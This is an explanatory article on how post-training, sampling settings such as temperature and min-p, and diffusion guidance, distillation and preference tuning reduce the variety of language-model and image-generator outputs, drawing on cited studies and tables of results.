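Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the stages, following three lines of models built on the same Olmo 3 base. Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly, both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

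The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the loss of variety to the training data. Think's examples came from only two models, and its outputs narrowed sharply on all 15 tasks during fine-tuning. The loss was especially large, nearly 80%, on questions about values and common misconceptions. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety at first but lost much of it during DPO. Think had little variety left by that stage. DPO makes only small changes to a model when the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes.

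This comparison is seriously confounded because Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's own fine-tuning therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, and the −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds of training. Nobody knows how much variety the base model would have kept if it had learned from Instruct's examples alone. Besides the number of sources, the two datasets differ in that Think's examples contain long reasoning and Instruct's do not. Still, the recovery is further evidence that fine-tuning on broader data can restore some of the variety that narrower data removed.

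Think's reasoning format does not cause its narrow range of answers. When the researchers made Think skip its reasoning, its final answers were about as similar to each other as before, but its accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on six tasks with checkable answers.

The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's diversity because their training changed them less than Think and Instruct, so the figure doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. In story writing, an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct to the base model more than 97% of the time, whereas RL-Zero and the base model were tied. Diversity also depended on the type of reward, with RL-Zero models keeping 99% of the base model's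 diversity when trained to follow instructions but only 88% when trained on code. Reinforcement learning did make Instruct less diverse on the school mathematics problems, removing another 37% of the base model's diversity.

Other models lose variety at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The result depends on the data and on how much variety earlier stages have left, so probably no single stage accounts for the loss in all assistants.

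### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which nobody will miss. Karouzos and colleagues separated their removal from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all of a model's answers, $D_a$, and among its correct answers only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that remains when only correct answers count is

$$\text{real narrowing} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

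Suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.12 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.11 among correct ones. The losses are 0.18 and 0.09, so half of the overall loss is a real narrowing among correct answers and the other half comes from removing errors.

| Task | Loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
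| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Most of the loss of variety in programs is a by-product of the model getting more of them right, but most of the loss is real for instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", which leave the content open. The split also depends on the measure. The figures in the table come from general text embeddings, which can miss differences in how programs work, and measures of program structure showed more narrowing among correct solutions. The loss can't be split this way for stories or metaphors, because no program can check which of them are correct.

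Counting only good answers can reverse the usual ranking. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, which found that preference-tuned models are more diverse than others among high-quality outputs. This finding and the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3 can both be true. For example, a base model might write ten stories, of which only three are readable, each with a different plot, while a tuned model writes ten readable stories with five plots between them. The base model's good stories are more varied on average because no two share a plot, but the tuned model gives the user more good plots to choose from.

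The two ways of counting suit different situations. Someone who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best will probably do better with the tuned model. But if thousands of people each ask for one story and publish it, the more relevant measure is how often two of them get the same plot, which a high rate of readable stories does not reduce.

### Rewarding variety directly

Comparing released models cannot show that a particular reward caused the narrowing, because the models differ in many ways. A stronger test is to change the reward and keep the rest of the training the same.

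GX-Chen and colleagues did this by giving good answers a bonus for being rare in the reference model, just large enough to cancel that model's imbalance. For a 60/40 split and $\beta = 0.05$, the rarer answer gets an extra $0.05 \times \ln(60/40)$, or about 0.02, and the best possible model then splits 50/50. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with the bonus gave both almost equally often, while ordinary training had nearly always settled on one. Training was otherwise the same, so the reward must have caused much of the collapse.

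Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current group of samples, so that outcomes no longer get extra reinforcement for being common. They tested this on a grid with several equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO went almost entirely to one region, while the corrected version found all of them.

Training can also reward answers for differing from one another. Nicolicioiu and colleagues added such a reward to GRPO in their path-finding task. Each attempt scored higher if fewer of the other attempts had used the same kinds of step, and the model then explored clearly more kinds of route. They compare this to DARLING, a method by Li and colleagues (2025) that groups similar answers and multiplies each answer's quality score by a diversity score. A nonsensical answer therefore scores close to zero, however unusual it is. Preference optimisation has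 similar variants. Song describes DivPO, which picks out rare but good answers for training, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

The gains are less clear on ordinary open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on real user conversations, then counted the meaningfully different answers it gave to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 to 3.96 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Two versions with the bonus reached 4.14 and 4.62, and their answers also scored better with a separate reward model. But semantic diversity, measured by embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with every method, with or without the bonus.

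## How much do temperature and other sampling settings change?

Sampling settings can spread a model's answers more evenly over options that already have a fair probability. They do very little to raise the chance of options whose probability is near zero, and post-training leaves assistants with many of those. Users can no longer change these settings on several of the leading models of 2026.

### How the settings work

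Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature, written $T$, divides the scores $z_i$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. This amounts to raising each original probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the result approaches greedy decoding.

Three other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's. In symbols, the surviving set $S$ is

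$$S_{\text{top-}k} = \{\,k \text{ largest } p_i\,\}, \qquad S_{\text{top-}p} = \text{smallest top set with } \sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge p, \qquad S_{\text{min-}p} = \{\,i : p_i \ge m \max_j p_j\,\}$$

The software then divides each surviving probability by the total for $S$, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only six tokens can follow. One of them, "of", would make no sense. The table shows each token's percentage chance and the effective number of options.

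| Setting | river | thief | weaver | glacier | kettle | of | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing removed | 50 | 30 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 70.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | <0.1 | 2.2 |
| Temperature 2 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
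| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 54.9 | 33.0 | 12.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Min-p, $m = 0.1$ | 51.5 | 30.9 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

Only the higher temperature adds variety. All three cut-offs reduce it, including min-p, which has a reputation for increasing diversity. Jiang and colleagues describe the settings of their main experiment (top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1) as highly random, but these produce less variety than sampling from the model's full distribution. If the river metaphor had a probability of 92%, top-p at 0.9 would remove all the alternatives, which would otherwise appear in 8% of answers.

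### What a high temperature costs

Cut-offs exist because a high temperature also makes nonsense more likely. In the table, "of" rises from 1% to 4.8%, but the problem is far worse with a real vocabulary. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens shared that last 1% equally, each would have a probability of one in ten million. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling, so about 94% of draws would then be unsuitable tokens.

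Applying top-p after the temperature would not help much here, because the five sensible tokens now hold only 6% of the probability, and the software would have to keep tens of thousands of others to reach 90%. Min-p at 0.1 would keep the five sensible tokens and remove all the unsuitable ones. Min-p allows a higher temperature than would otherwise work, and any gain in variety comes from the temperature.

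Milder settings can still degrade a long text, because one odd token makes others more likely, as Cao and colleagues suggested for base models.

There are few direct measurements of how much coherence is lost at higher temperatures. spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026) quotes a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found that temperature had a weak correlation with novelty and a moderate one with incoherence. This suggests that the gain in novelty may not be worth the loss of coherence, but correlations don't show how large that loss is for a given increase in temperature, and current models may stay coherent at higher temperatures than those of 2024.

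### Options the model has all but ruled out

Temperature has a simple effect on the odds between two tokens:

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

At a temperature of 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. This helps a lot when the alternatives are merely uncommon, but much less when the odds against them start in the thousands or millions. For example, if a river has a probability of 85% and three other comparisons have 5% each, a temperature of 2 reduces the river's share to 58%.

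*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows how large the odds can be. The researchers gave GPT-4o a target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one answer per call. They made 200 separate calls for each of seven targets, at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

GPT-4o met only the trivial target of answering 5 every time. For each of the other six targets, it gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls. When it was supposed to choose equally among the numbers 1 to 5, its most common choice made up 94.3% of its answers. When asked to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never use 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1.

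The stated probabilities also affected the model's answer. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, it always answered A, and when the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B. It behaved as if it had been asked for the more likely option rather than a random draw.

The researchers then measured the gap between the scores of the top two options for these answers. The gap is in nats (natural-log units), so a gap of $g$ means odds of $e^g$ to 1. The table gives the gap and the odds for two of the targets.

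| Requested split | Odds that would produce it | Measured gap (nats) | Odds at temperature 1 | Odds at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 to 1 | 9.21 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 70/30 | 2.3 to 1 | 14.75 | 2.5 million to 1 | 1,600 to 1 |

With the smaller gap, someone would need about 6,900 calls at temperature 1 for an even chance of seeing the second option at least once, and about 70 calls at temperature 2. Producing a 70/30 split from the larger gap would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allowed no more than 2. No temperature can produce an exact 50/50 split from unequal scores. Asking for the split had also widened the gap between A and B, which was only 6.50 when the prompt did not mention probabilities.

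Higher temperatures also made little difference on a more realistic task. The researchers had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of people with different ages, incomes and political views. Across 13 questions, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey results was 47.9% at a temperature of 1 and 46.3% at 1.5. Varying top-p between 0.5 and 1 changed this share by less than a percentage point.

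In a related test, they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times. The average entropy of the answers corresponds to an effective number of 1.16 answers at a temperature of 1 and 1.24 at 1.5. Changing the wording of the question and the order of the options between calls raised the effective number to 1.75, so in this case the prompt mattered much more than the temperature.

Not all models show gaps this large. The researchers repeated the first experiment with newer models, and GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 46% of the time when it should have chosen each of five numbers 20% of the time. This was far below GPT-4o's near-certainty. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Changing the temperature could therefore affect GPT-5.4's answers a good deal but Claude Sonnet 4.5's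 hardly at all.

These tasks also have very short answers, and a single draw determines each one. A story involves hundreds of draws, and a higher temperature affects all of them. In many draws where the leading options are almost equally likely, those options are probably different ways of saying the same thing, so the wording may change well before the plot does.

### The min-p test

Jiang and colleagues tested whether different sampling settings would make answers to open-ended requests less alike. They raised the temperature to 2, turned off top-p and set min-p to 0.1. Very high similarity became less common, but 81% of answer pairs still had an embedding similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

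The formulas suggest that so much similarity remained partly because min-p can still remove less likely comparisons. If the software applies the temperature first, a cut-off at one-tenth of the top token's new probability corresponds to one-hundredth of its original probability. A comparison that starts at 0.5% when the river has 90% would still be removed. If the software applies min-p first, the cut-off is one-tenth of the original probability, and even a comparison at 8% would be removed.

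An earlier version of the Hivemind paper concluded that the problem needed solutions "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not show that other changes to sampling or prompts would fail. They add that the paper had not shown that any change in training would reduce the similarity.

They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. Schaeffer had earlier led a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected, and it found no advantage over ordinary sampling or top-p in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The developers' first evaluation had left out a third of the scores. If min-p does not increase diversity, its failure in the Hivemind test does not show that every method applied during generation has the same weakness.

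The objection is right about the broad conclusion, and prompts in particular can change what a model returns. But the test also doubled the temperature, so it provides some evidence about temperature as well as min-p. Even with much flatter probabilities, most pairs stayed above a threshold that only 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed.

The two sides are now closer than they were. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call sampling methods an important part of the solution, but they argue that relying on them alone leaves too much to users, who must choose and configure the right method. They therefore also want training that preserves variety by default.

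### Which models still have these controls?

That argument has become stronger because users of many leading models can no longer change the sampling settings. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model has a temperature or top-p setting.

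Anthropic removed sampling controls in stages. It first stopped accepting temperature and top-p together, a restriction that applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, it rejects any request that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports a similar change at Google, citing the company's own migration guide.

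| Developer | Models | What happens to temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning turned off |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | Values other than the default cause an error |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developers must leave them out |
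| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The model ignores them |

Someone who compares several temperatures on one of these Gemini models for research will get results for each, with no error to show that the setting had no effect. OpenAI's restriction also blocks access to token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can measure the gaps in GPT-6 Astra as the researchers did for GPT-4o.

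Models without these controls still sample at random, using settings the developer chooses, so repeating a request can still produce an uncommon answer. The effort setting, which is still available, controls how much a model reasons and is meant to balance quality against cost, not to vary the answers. Removing the sampling controls takes little away from people who want identical answers, since, according to Anthropic, a temperature of 0 never guaranteed them on earlier Claude models.

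People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can still set the temperature and cut-offs themselves. Users of OpenAI's smaller models can do so if they turn off reasoning, which may be acceptable for a slogan or a list of names but less so for a complicated design. For everyone else, the main control left is the prompt, which Anthropic also recommends using. Prompting can even get around the problem of very large gaps. Models that fail to draw from a distribution can often describe it accurately, so a user can ask for the description and have ordinary software make the draw.

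## Why do image generators keep returning the same composition?

Diffusion training pushes an image generator to cover the full range of its training pictures. Developers then add guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely, distillation to make generation faster, and tuning on people's preferences to make the results more attractive. Each of these techniques can reduce the variety that the random starting noise would otherwise produce.

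### From adversarial networks to diffusion

Generative adversarial networks, the dominant image generators before diffusion models, had an extreme form of the problem. One network, the generator, made pictures, and a second, the discriminator, learned to tell them from real ones. The generator was trained only to fool the discriminator, so if a few convincing faces were enough, training didn't penalise it for never making others. Researchers called this failure "mode collapse", and the term later spread to language models.

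Diffusion training does penalise omissions. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, give the usual objective. The network $D_\theta$ receives a training picture $y$ with random noise $n$ added at noise level $\sigma$, and learns to recover the picture by minimising the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\sigma,n}\,\lVert D_\theta(y+n;\sigma)-y\rVert^2$$

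The loss is averaged over every training picture, so a network that ignored foxes facing left would restore them badly and have a higher loss. When the noise is so heavy that the fox could be facing either way, the network minimizes its error by predicting an average of the possibilities, weighted by how common they are.

Generation therefore starts near the average of the training pictures, then sets the layout and finally the details. The starting noise influences which picture results. The unguided models that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained produced single attributes in roughly the same proportions as the training data. But pictures generated from prompts are often more alike than skewed training data would explain.

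### How guidance works

Guidance is the first suspect because nearly all large image generators rely on it. Without it, prompted pictures tend to be varied but fuzzy. Developers usually leave out the prompt for 10–20% of the training examples, so that one network can make predictions with or without a prompt. At each step of generation, the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

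$$\text{guided prediction} = \gamma \times \text{prompted} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{unprompted}$$

A guidance strength of $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary prompted sampling. At $\gamma = 7.5$, guidance moves the prediction 7.5 times as far from the unprompted prediction as the prompt alone would. Some papers assign ordinary prompted sampling a strength of 0 instead of 1, so the same setting appears as 6.5.

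A common interpretation is that guidance samples from a sharpened distribution. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the prompt given the picture, or roughly how well the prompt would suit the picture as a caption. Guidance raises this probability to the power $\gamma$. Suppose two compositions are otherwise equally likely, but one fits the prompt 1.5 times as well. Without guidance, they split 60/40. At $\gamma = 7.5$, the odds become $1.5^{7.5}$, or about 21 to 1, a split of about 95/5.

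Short prompts often produce a centred subject on a plain background, perhaps because they resemble captions for close-ups. "A photo of a fox" is a natural caption for a close-up of a fox. If the fox were a small figure in a wide forest scene, the caption would probably mention the forest.

### Why the power rule is only approximate

The power rule does not exactly describe what guidance produces. The software combines predictions for noisy pictures, and sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from sharpening the original and then adding noise. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that two standard sampling methods produce different distributions with the same guidance, and that neither follows the power rule.

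The difference can be large in the early steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues built a one-dimensional example with two groups of valid outputs and a mathematically perfect denoiser. With a guidance strength of 6, the sampler produced almost nothing from one of the groups because early guidance had pushed the samples outside the range of the data. When they turned guidance off in the early steps, the sampler produced both groups again. In real generators, they observed that early guidance pushed samples towards a handful of "template images" for each prompt.

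Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact solution for a simplified case. They represent the pictures that suit a prompt as several bell-shaped clusters, all equally far from a centre $\bar\mu$. Each cluster $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$, a share $\pi_k$ and the same spread $\Sigma$. A single cluster at the centre represents the unprompted pictures, because generators make much cruder pictures without a prompt. The distribution with guidance is then

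$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) = W_\gamma(x) \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\; \bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\; \gamma\Sigma\big)$$

$$W_\gamma(x) = \gamma^{n/2} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert z(x) \rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to the picture $x$, measured relative to the spread $\Sigma$.

The sum represents magnification, in which each cluster moves $\gamma$ times as far from the centre, exaggerating whatever makes it distinctive. The weight $W_\gamma$ brings the samples closer together because it is highest for the picture generated from zero noise and lower for pictures that require larger starting noise. The weight varies this way because the magnified clusters would keep their original shares only if the starting noise had a variance of $\gamma$. The software uses noise with a variance of 1, so too many of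 the pictures come from the middle of the noise range.

This solution gives a milder result than the power rule in the earlier example. Suppose two well-separated compositions lie on a line, with a 60/40 split before guidance, and low noise values lead to the more common one. Noise with a variance of 7.5 would preserve the split, so the boundary between the compositions must lie at $0.253 \times \sqrt{7.5} \approx 0.69$. Ordinary noise falls below 0.69 in about 76% of draws, which gives a split of 76/24, compared with 95/5 under the power rule.

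Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a limit on this concentration. The factor $(\gamma-1)/(2\gamma)$ is always below one half, so the weight is never narrower than a bell curve with the spread of a single cluster. The share of rarer compositions can still shrink toward zero, because guidance also moves the clusters further apart. In the two-composition example, the more common one's share is 81% at $\gamma = 12$ and approaches 100% as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, though far more slowly than under the power rule.

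### Testing the theory on real generators

The researchers tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 (a newer open generator) and smaller models they trained themselves. They made 10,000 pictures for each prompt at each guidance strength, using the same starting noises every time, and sorted the pictures into clusters.

Stronger guidance moved the clusters away from the average unprompted picture, but there was no net movement along randomly chosen directions. This is only weak support for the theory, since the researchers had used the most strongly guided pictures to define the direction of movement. The shape of the clusters is better evidence, because their distributions became lopsided as guidance increased, in the way the weight $W_\gamma$ predicts.

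The most direct test used only FLUX.2 and prompts with two natural outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. The researchers screened 54 prompts and kept the 29 that produced both outcomes reasonably often. They then made 512 pictures for each prompt at five guidance strengths from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled the outcomes. To predict which outcome would become more common, they looked at pictures generated from noise with its coarse structure removed. They did not set the noise to exactly zero because that often produced badly distorted images.

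For prompts that began with a nearly even split between two outcomes, the predicted outcome became more common as guidance increased, though the other still appeared. The simple power rule gives little reason to expect this shift, since a fox facing left fits the prompt as well as one facing right. The typical shift is probably smaller, because the main results include only the five prompts with the largest increases.

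The theory also unrealistically assumes that the network has learned perfectly and that prompted and unprompted pictures are equally spread out within each cluster, although unprompted pictures should vary far more.

### Turning guidance off for some steps

If early guidance fixes the composition, removing it from the early steps should restore variety without making pictures fuzzy. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this on generators that make pictures of a named category, such as castles. They left each network unchanged and varied only the steps at which guidance was active.

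Their largest model worked best with guidance in 6 of its 32 steps, all at medium noise levels. Its FID, which measures how far generated pictures as a group are from real ones, improved from 1.81 to 1.40. A smaller model's FID improved from 2.23 to 1.68. On a related measure, most of the gain came from covering more of the range of real pictures, with little change in the realism of individual generated pictures.

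This is strong evidence that guidance causes some of the narrowing, and limiting it also saves a little computing time. In Stable Diffusion XL, limiting guidance likewise kept the pictures crisp with less loss of variety and less oversaturated colour, though the researchers judged this mainly by eye. Oversaturation is a familiar side effect of guidance, and *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) also attributes it to guidance strengths above 1.

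### Fewer steps, less influence for the noise

An ordinary diffusion model may need 50 steps to make a picture. Distillation trains a faster version that needs between one and eight. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) compared Stable Diffusion XL with a four-step distilled version. They made 100 pictures for each of five prompts and used DreamSim, a distance metric designed to match human judgements of visual similarity, to measure how different the pictures were.

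| Prompt | Original model | Four-step version | Change | Original for step one, then four-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach at sunset | 0.396 | 0.271 | −32% | 0.373 |
| Person | 0.484 | 0.347 | −28% | 0.461 |
| Futuristic city | 0.237 | 0.198 | −16% | 0.283 |
| Cute puppy | 0.233 | 0.199 | −15% | 0.265 |
| Art in Van Gogh's style | 0.337 | 0.305 | −9% | 0.366 |
| Average | 0.337 | 0.264 | −22% | 0.350 |

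The distilled version that generates images in four steps lost 22% of the original model's average diversity. To find out when that diversity was lost, Gandikota and Bau computed the finished image implied by each step's noise estimate. The original model took about 30% of its steps to settle an image's main structure, but distilled versions settled it in the first step, so different starting noises led to similar layouts.

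The distilled models still contained the information needed to make other pictures. Add-ons trained on the original model to change a person's age or apply a crayon style also worked on the distilled ones. The last column of the table suggests that the first step caused the loss of variety. Using the original model for that step alone restored the variety, and each picture still took 0.64 seconds instead of 9.22. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer must hold both models.

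The mixed method produced more varied images than the original on three of the five prompts, so it did more than undo the effect of distillation. It worked best with almost no guidance in the borrowed step, so part of the gain may have come from removing early guidance. Distillation and guidance are hard to separate as causes because, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, developers routinely train fast models to imitate guided ones, and the fast models then inherit the effects of guidance.

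Some distillation methods also use a discriminator like those in adversarial networks. This could reintroduce those networks' tendency to produce limited variety, since a generator can fool a discriminator without covering every kind of picture, but the comparison did not isolate the discriminator's effect.

The problem persists in newer fast generators. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small, fast version of FLUX.2 gives nearly the same picture of a cat with sunglasses from different starting noises. Slower models can be repetitive too. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly redundant portraits of a woman from FLUX.1-dev, an older version that takes many steps.

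### Tuning on what people like

Developers can also tune an image generator with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this tuning affects FLUX.1-dev. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, artistic styles, layouts or tones, and measured how much the pictures varied.

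| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Sameness of faces | Range of styles | Spread of layouts | Variation in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| Tuned with a corrected reward | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

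Lower values are better in the first column, and higher values are better in the others. Flow-GRPO cut the range of styles by three-quarters and the spread of layouts by almost a third. It also raised the reward model's score from 0.310 to 0.367, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Requests for black-and-white or dimly lit pictures tended to produce the same polished look.

These figures compare pictures from different prompts, so they show that tuned models did not produce the variety requested, but they don't measure how similar repeated pictures from one prompt were.

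Chen and colleagues trace the narrowing to the reward model's bias toward smooth, glossy pictures. For example, the reward model gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture even though the prompt asked for minimalism. They learned a correction for this bias and tuned the generator again. The corrected version scored higher on the reward than the untuned model (0.343) and was more varied on all four measures. Preference tuning therefore need not reduce variety. The result with SRPO, which improved three of the four measures, supports this.

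*Beyond the Dirac Delta (2026)* makes the stronger claim that this kind of training inherently collapses towards a single output. That is true when the objective rewards only the highest score, but a strong enough KL penalty keeps the model producing other outputs, as it does in language models. The same paper reports a training method that gave 4% to 81% more diversity than other methods when they matched the training goal equally well, so the collapse is at least partly avoidable. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) links the loss of diversity to pushing a reward too far, which can also make a picture's subject unrecognisable.

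### Can better noise bring the variety back?

If a generator can no longer make other compositions, changing its starting noise will not help. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Never Too Late* with two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. Their method makes four pictures, scores how good they are and how different they are from one another, and adjusts the four starting noises to improve both scores. It repeats these steps without changing the prompt or the network.

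The table shows the Vendi score (at most 4 for four pictures), the DreamSim distance, and a predicted human preference score as a check on quality.

| Generator and noise | Vendi score | DreamSim distance | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, ordinary noise | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, best four of 64 | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
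| FLUX.1-schnell, ordinary noise | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, best four of 64 | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The networks could therefore make much more varied pictures than they usually did. The perfect Vendi score makes the method look better than it is, because the method optimised a closely related measure, but the DreamSim distance also rose by 74% for SDXL-Turbo and 45% for FLUX.1-schnell. The "best four of 64" rows come from an earlier method that selects a varied set from ordinary random draws. They show that ordinary noise can produce some of this variety, but too rarely for someone who makes only four pictures to see much of it.

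The main drawback is the time it takes. Each round of optimisation took about 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.1 seconds for FLUX.1-schnell, and these experiments allowed up to 150 and 80 rounds respectively. A set of four images could take about a minute and a half with FLUX.1-schnell. Smaller gains in variety take much less time. In one setting, optimisation with SDXL-Turbo took about two seconds to produce a more varied set than the selection method produced in eleven.

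Optimisation mostly changed the low frequencies of the noise, which are its broad patches of light and dark. This fits Pfrommer and colleagues' finding that coarse noise determines layout. Harrington and colleagues then started from pink noise, which has stronger low frequencies. Without any optimisation, this raised the DreamSim distance from 0.262 to 0.296 for SDXL-Turbo and from 0.307 to 0.362 for FLUX.1-schnell, with little change in quality. Shi and colleagues found that changes to the fine grain are more likely to damage the picture, so their method leaves the fine grain unchanged.

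Noise optimisation also increased variety for prompts averaging 67 words. On these prompts, it raised the Vendi score of FLUX.1-schnell's four pictures from 1.79 to 2.32. Detailed prompts leave less unspecified, so some of their lower variety is expected.

### Pushing pictures apart

Other methods generate several pictures together and push them apart during denoising. In *STRIDE*, Yadav, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared one of these, SPELL, with other remedies on SD3.5 Turbo, a four-step generator, using ten pictures for each of 2,000 captions. The last column measures distance from real photographs, so lower is better.

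| Remedy | Similarity within a prompt | Match to prompt | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.771 | 26.77 | 9.62 |
| Pink starting noise | 0.749 | 26.72 | 9.14 |
| Noise inside the network (STRIDE) | 0.725 | 26.69 | 8.68 |
| Original model for the first step | 0.679 | 26.70 | 7.12 |
| Repulsion (SPELL) | 0.603 | 24.44 | 39.91 |

Repulsion reduced similarity the most, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and were about four times as far from real photographs. Some of this variety must be distortion, so the result is weak evidence of which realistic compositions the generator had been suppressing. Gandikota and Bau's remedy reduced similarity and also brought the pictures closer to real photographs. This result, from a second generator, supports their account of the first step.

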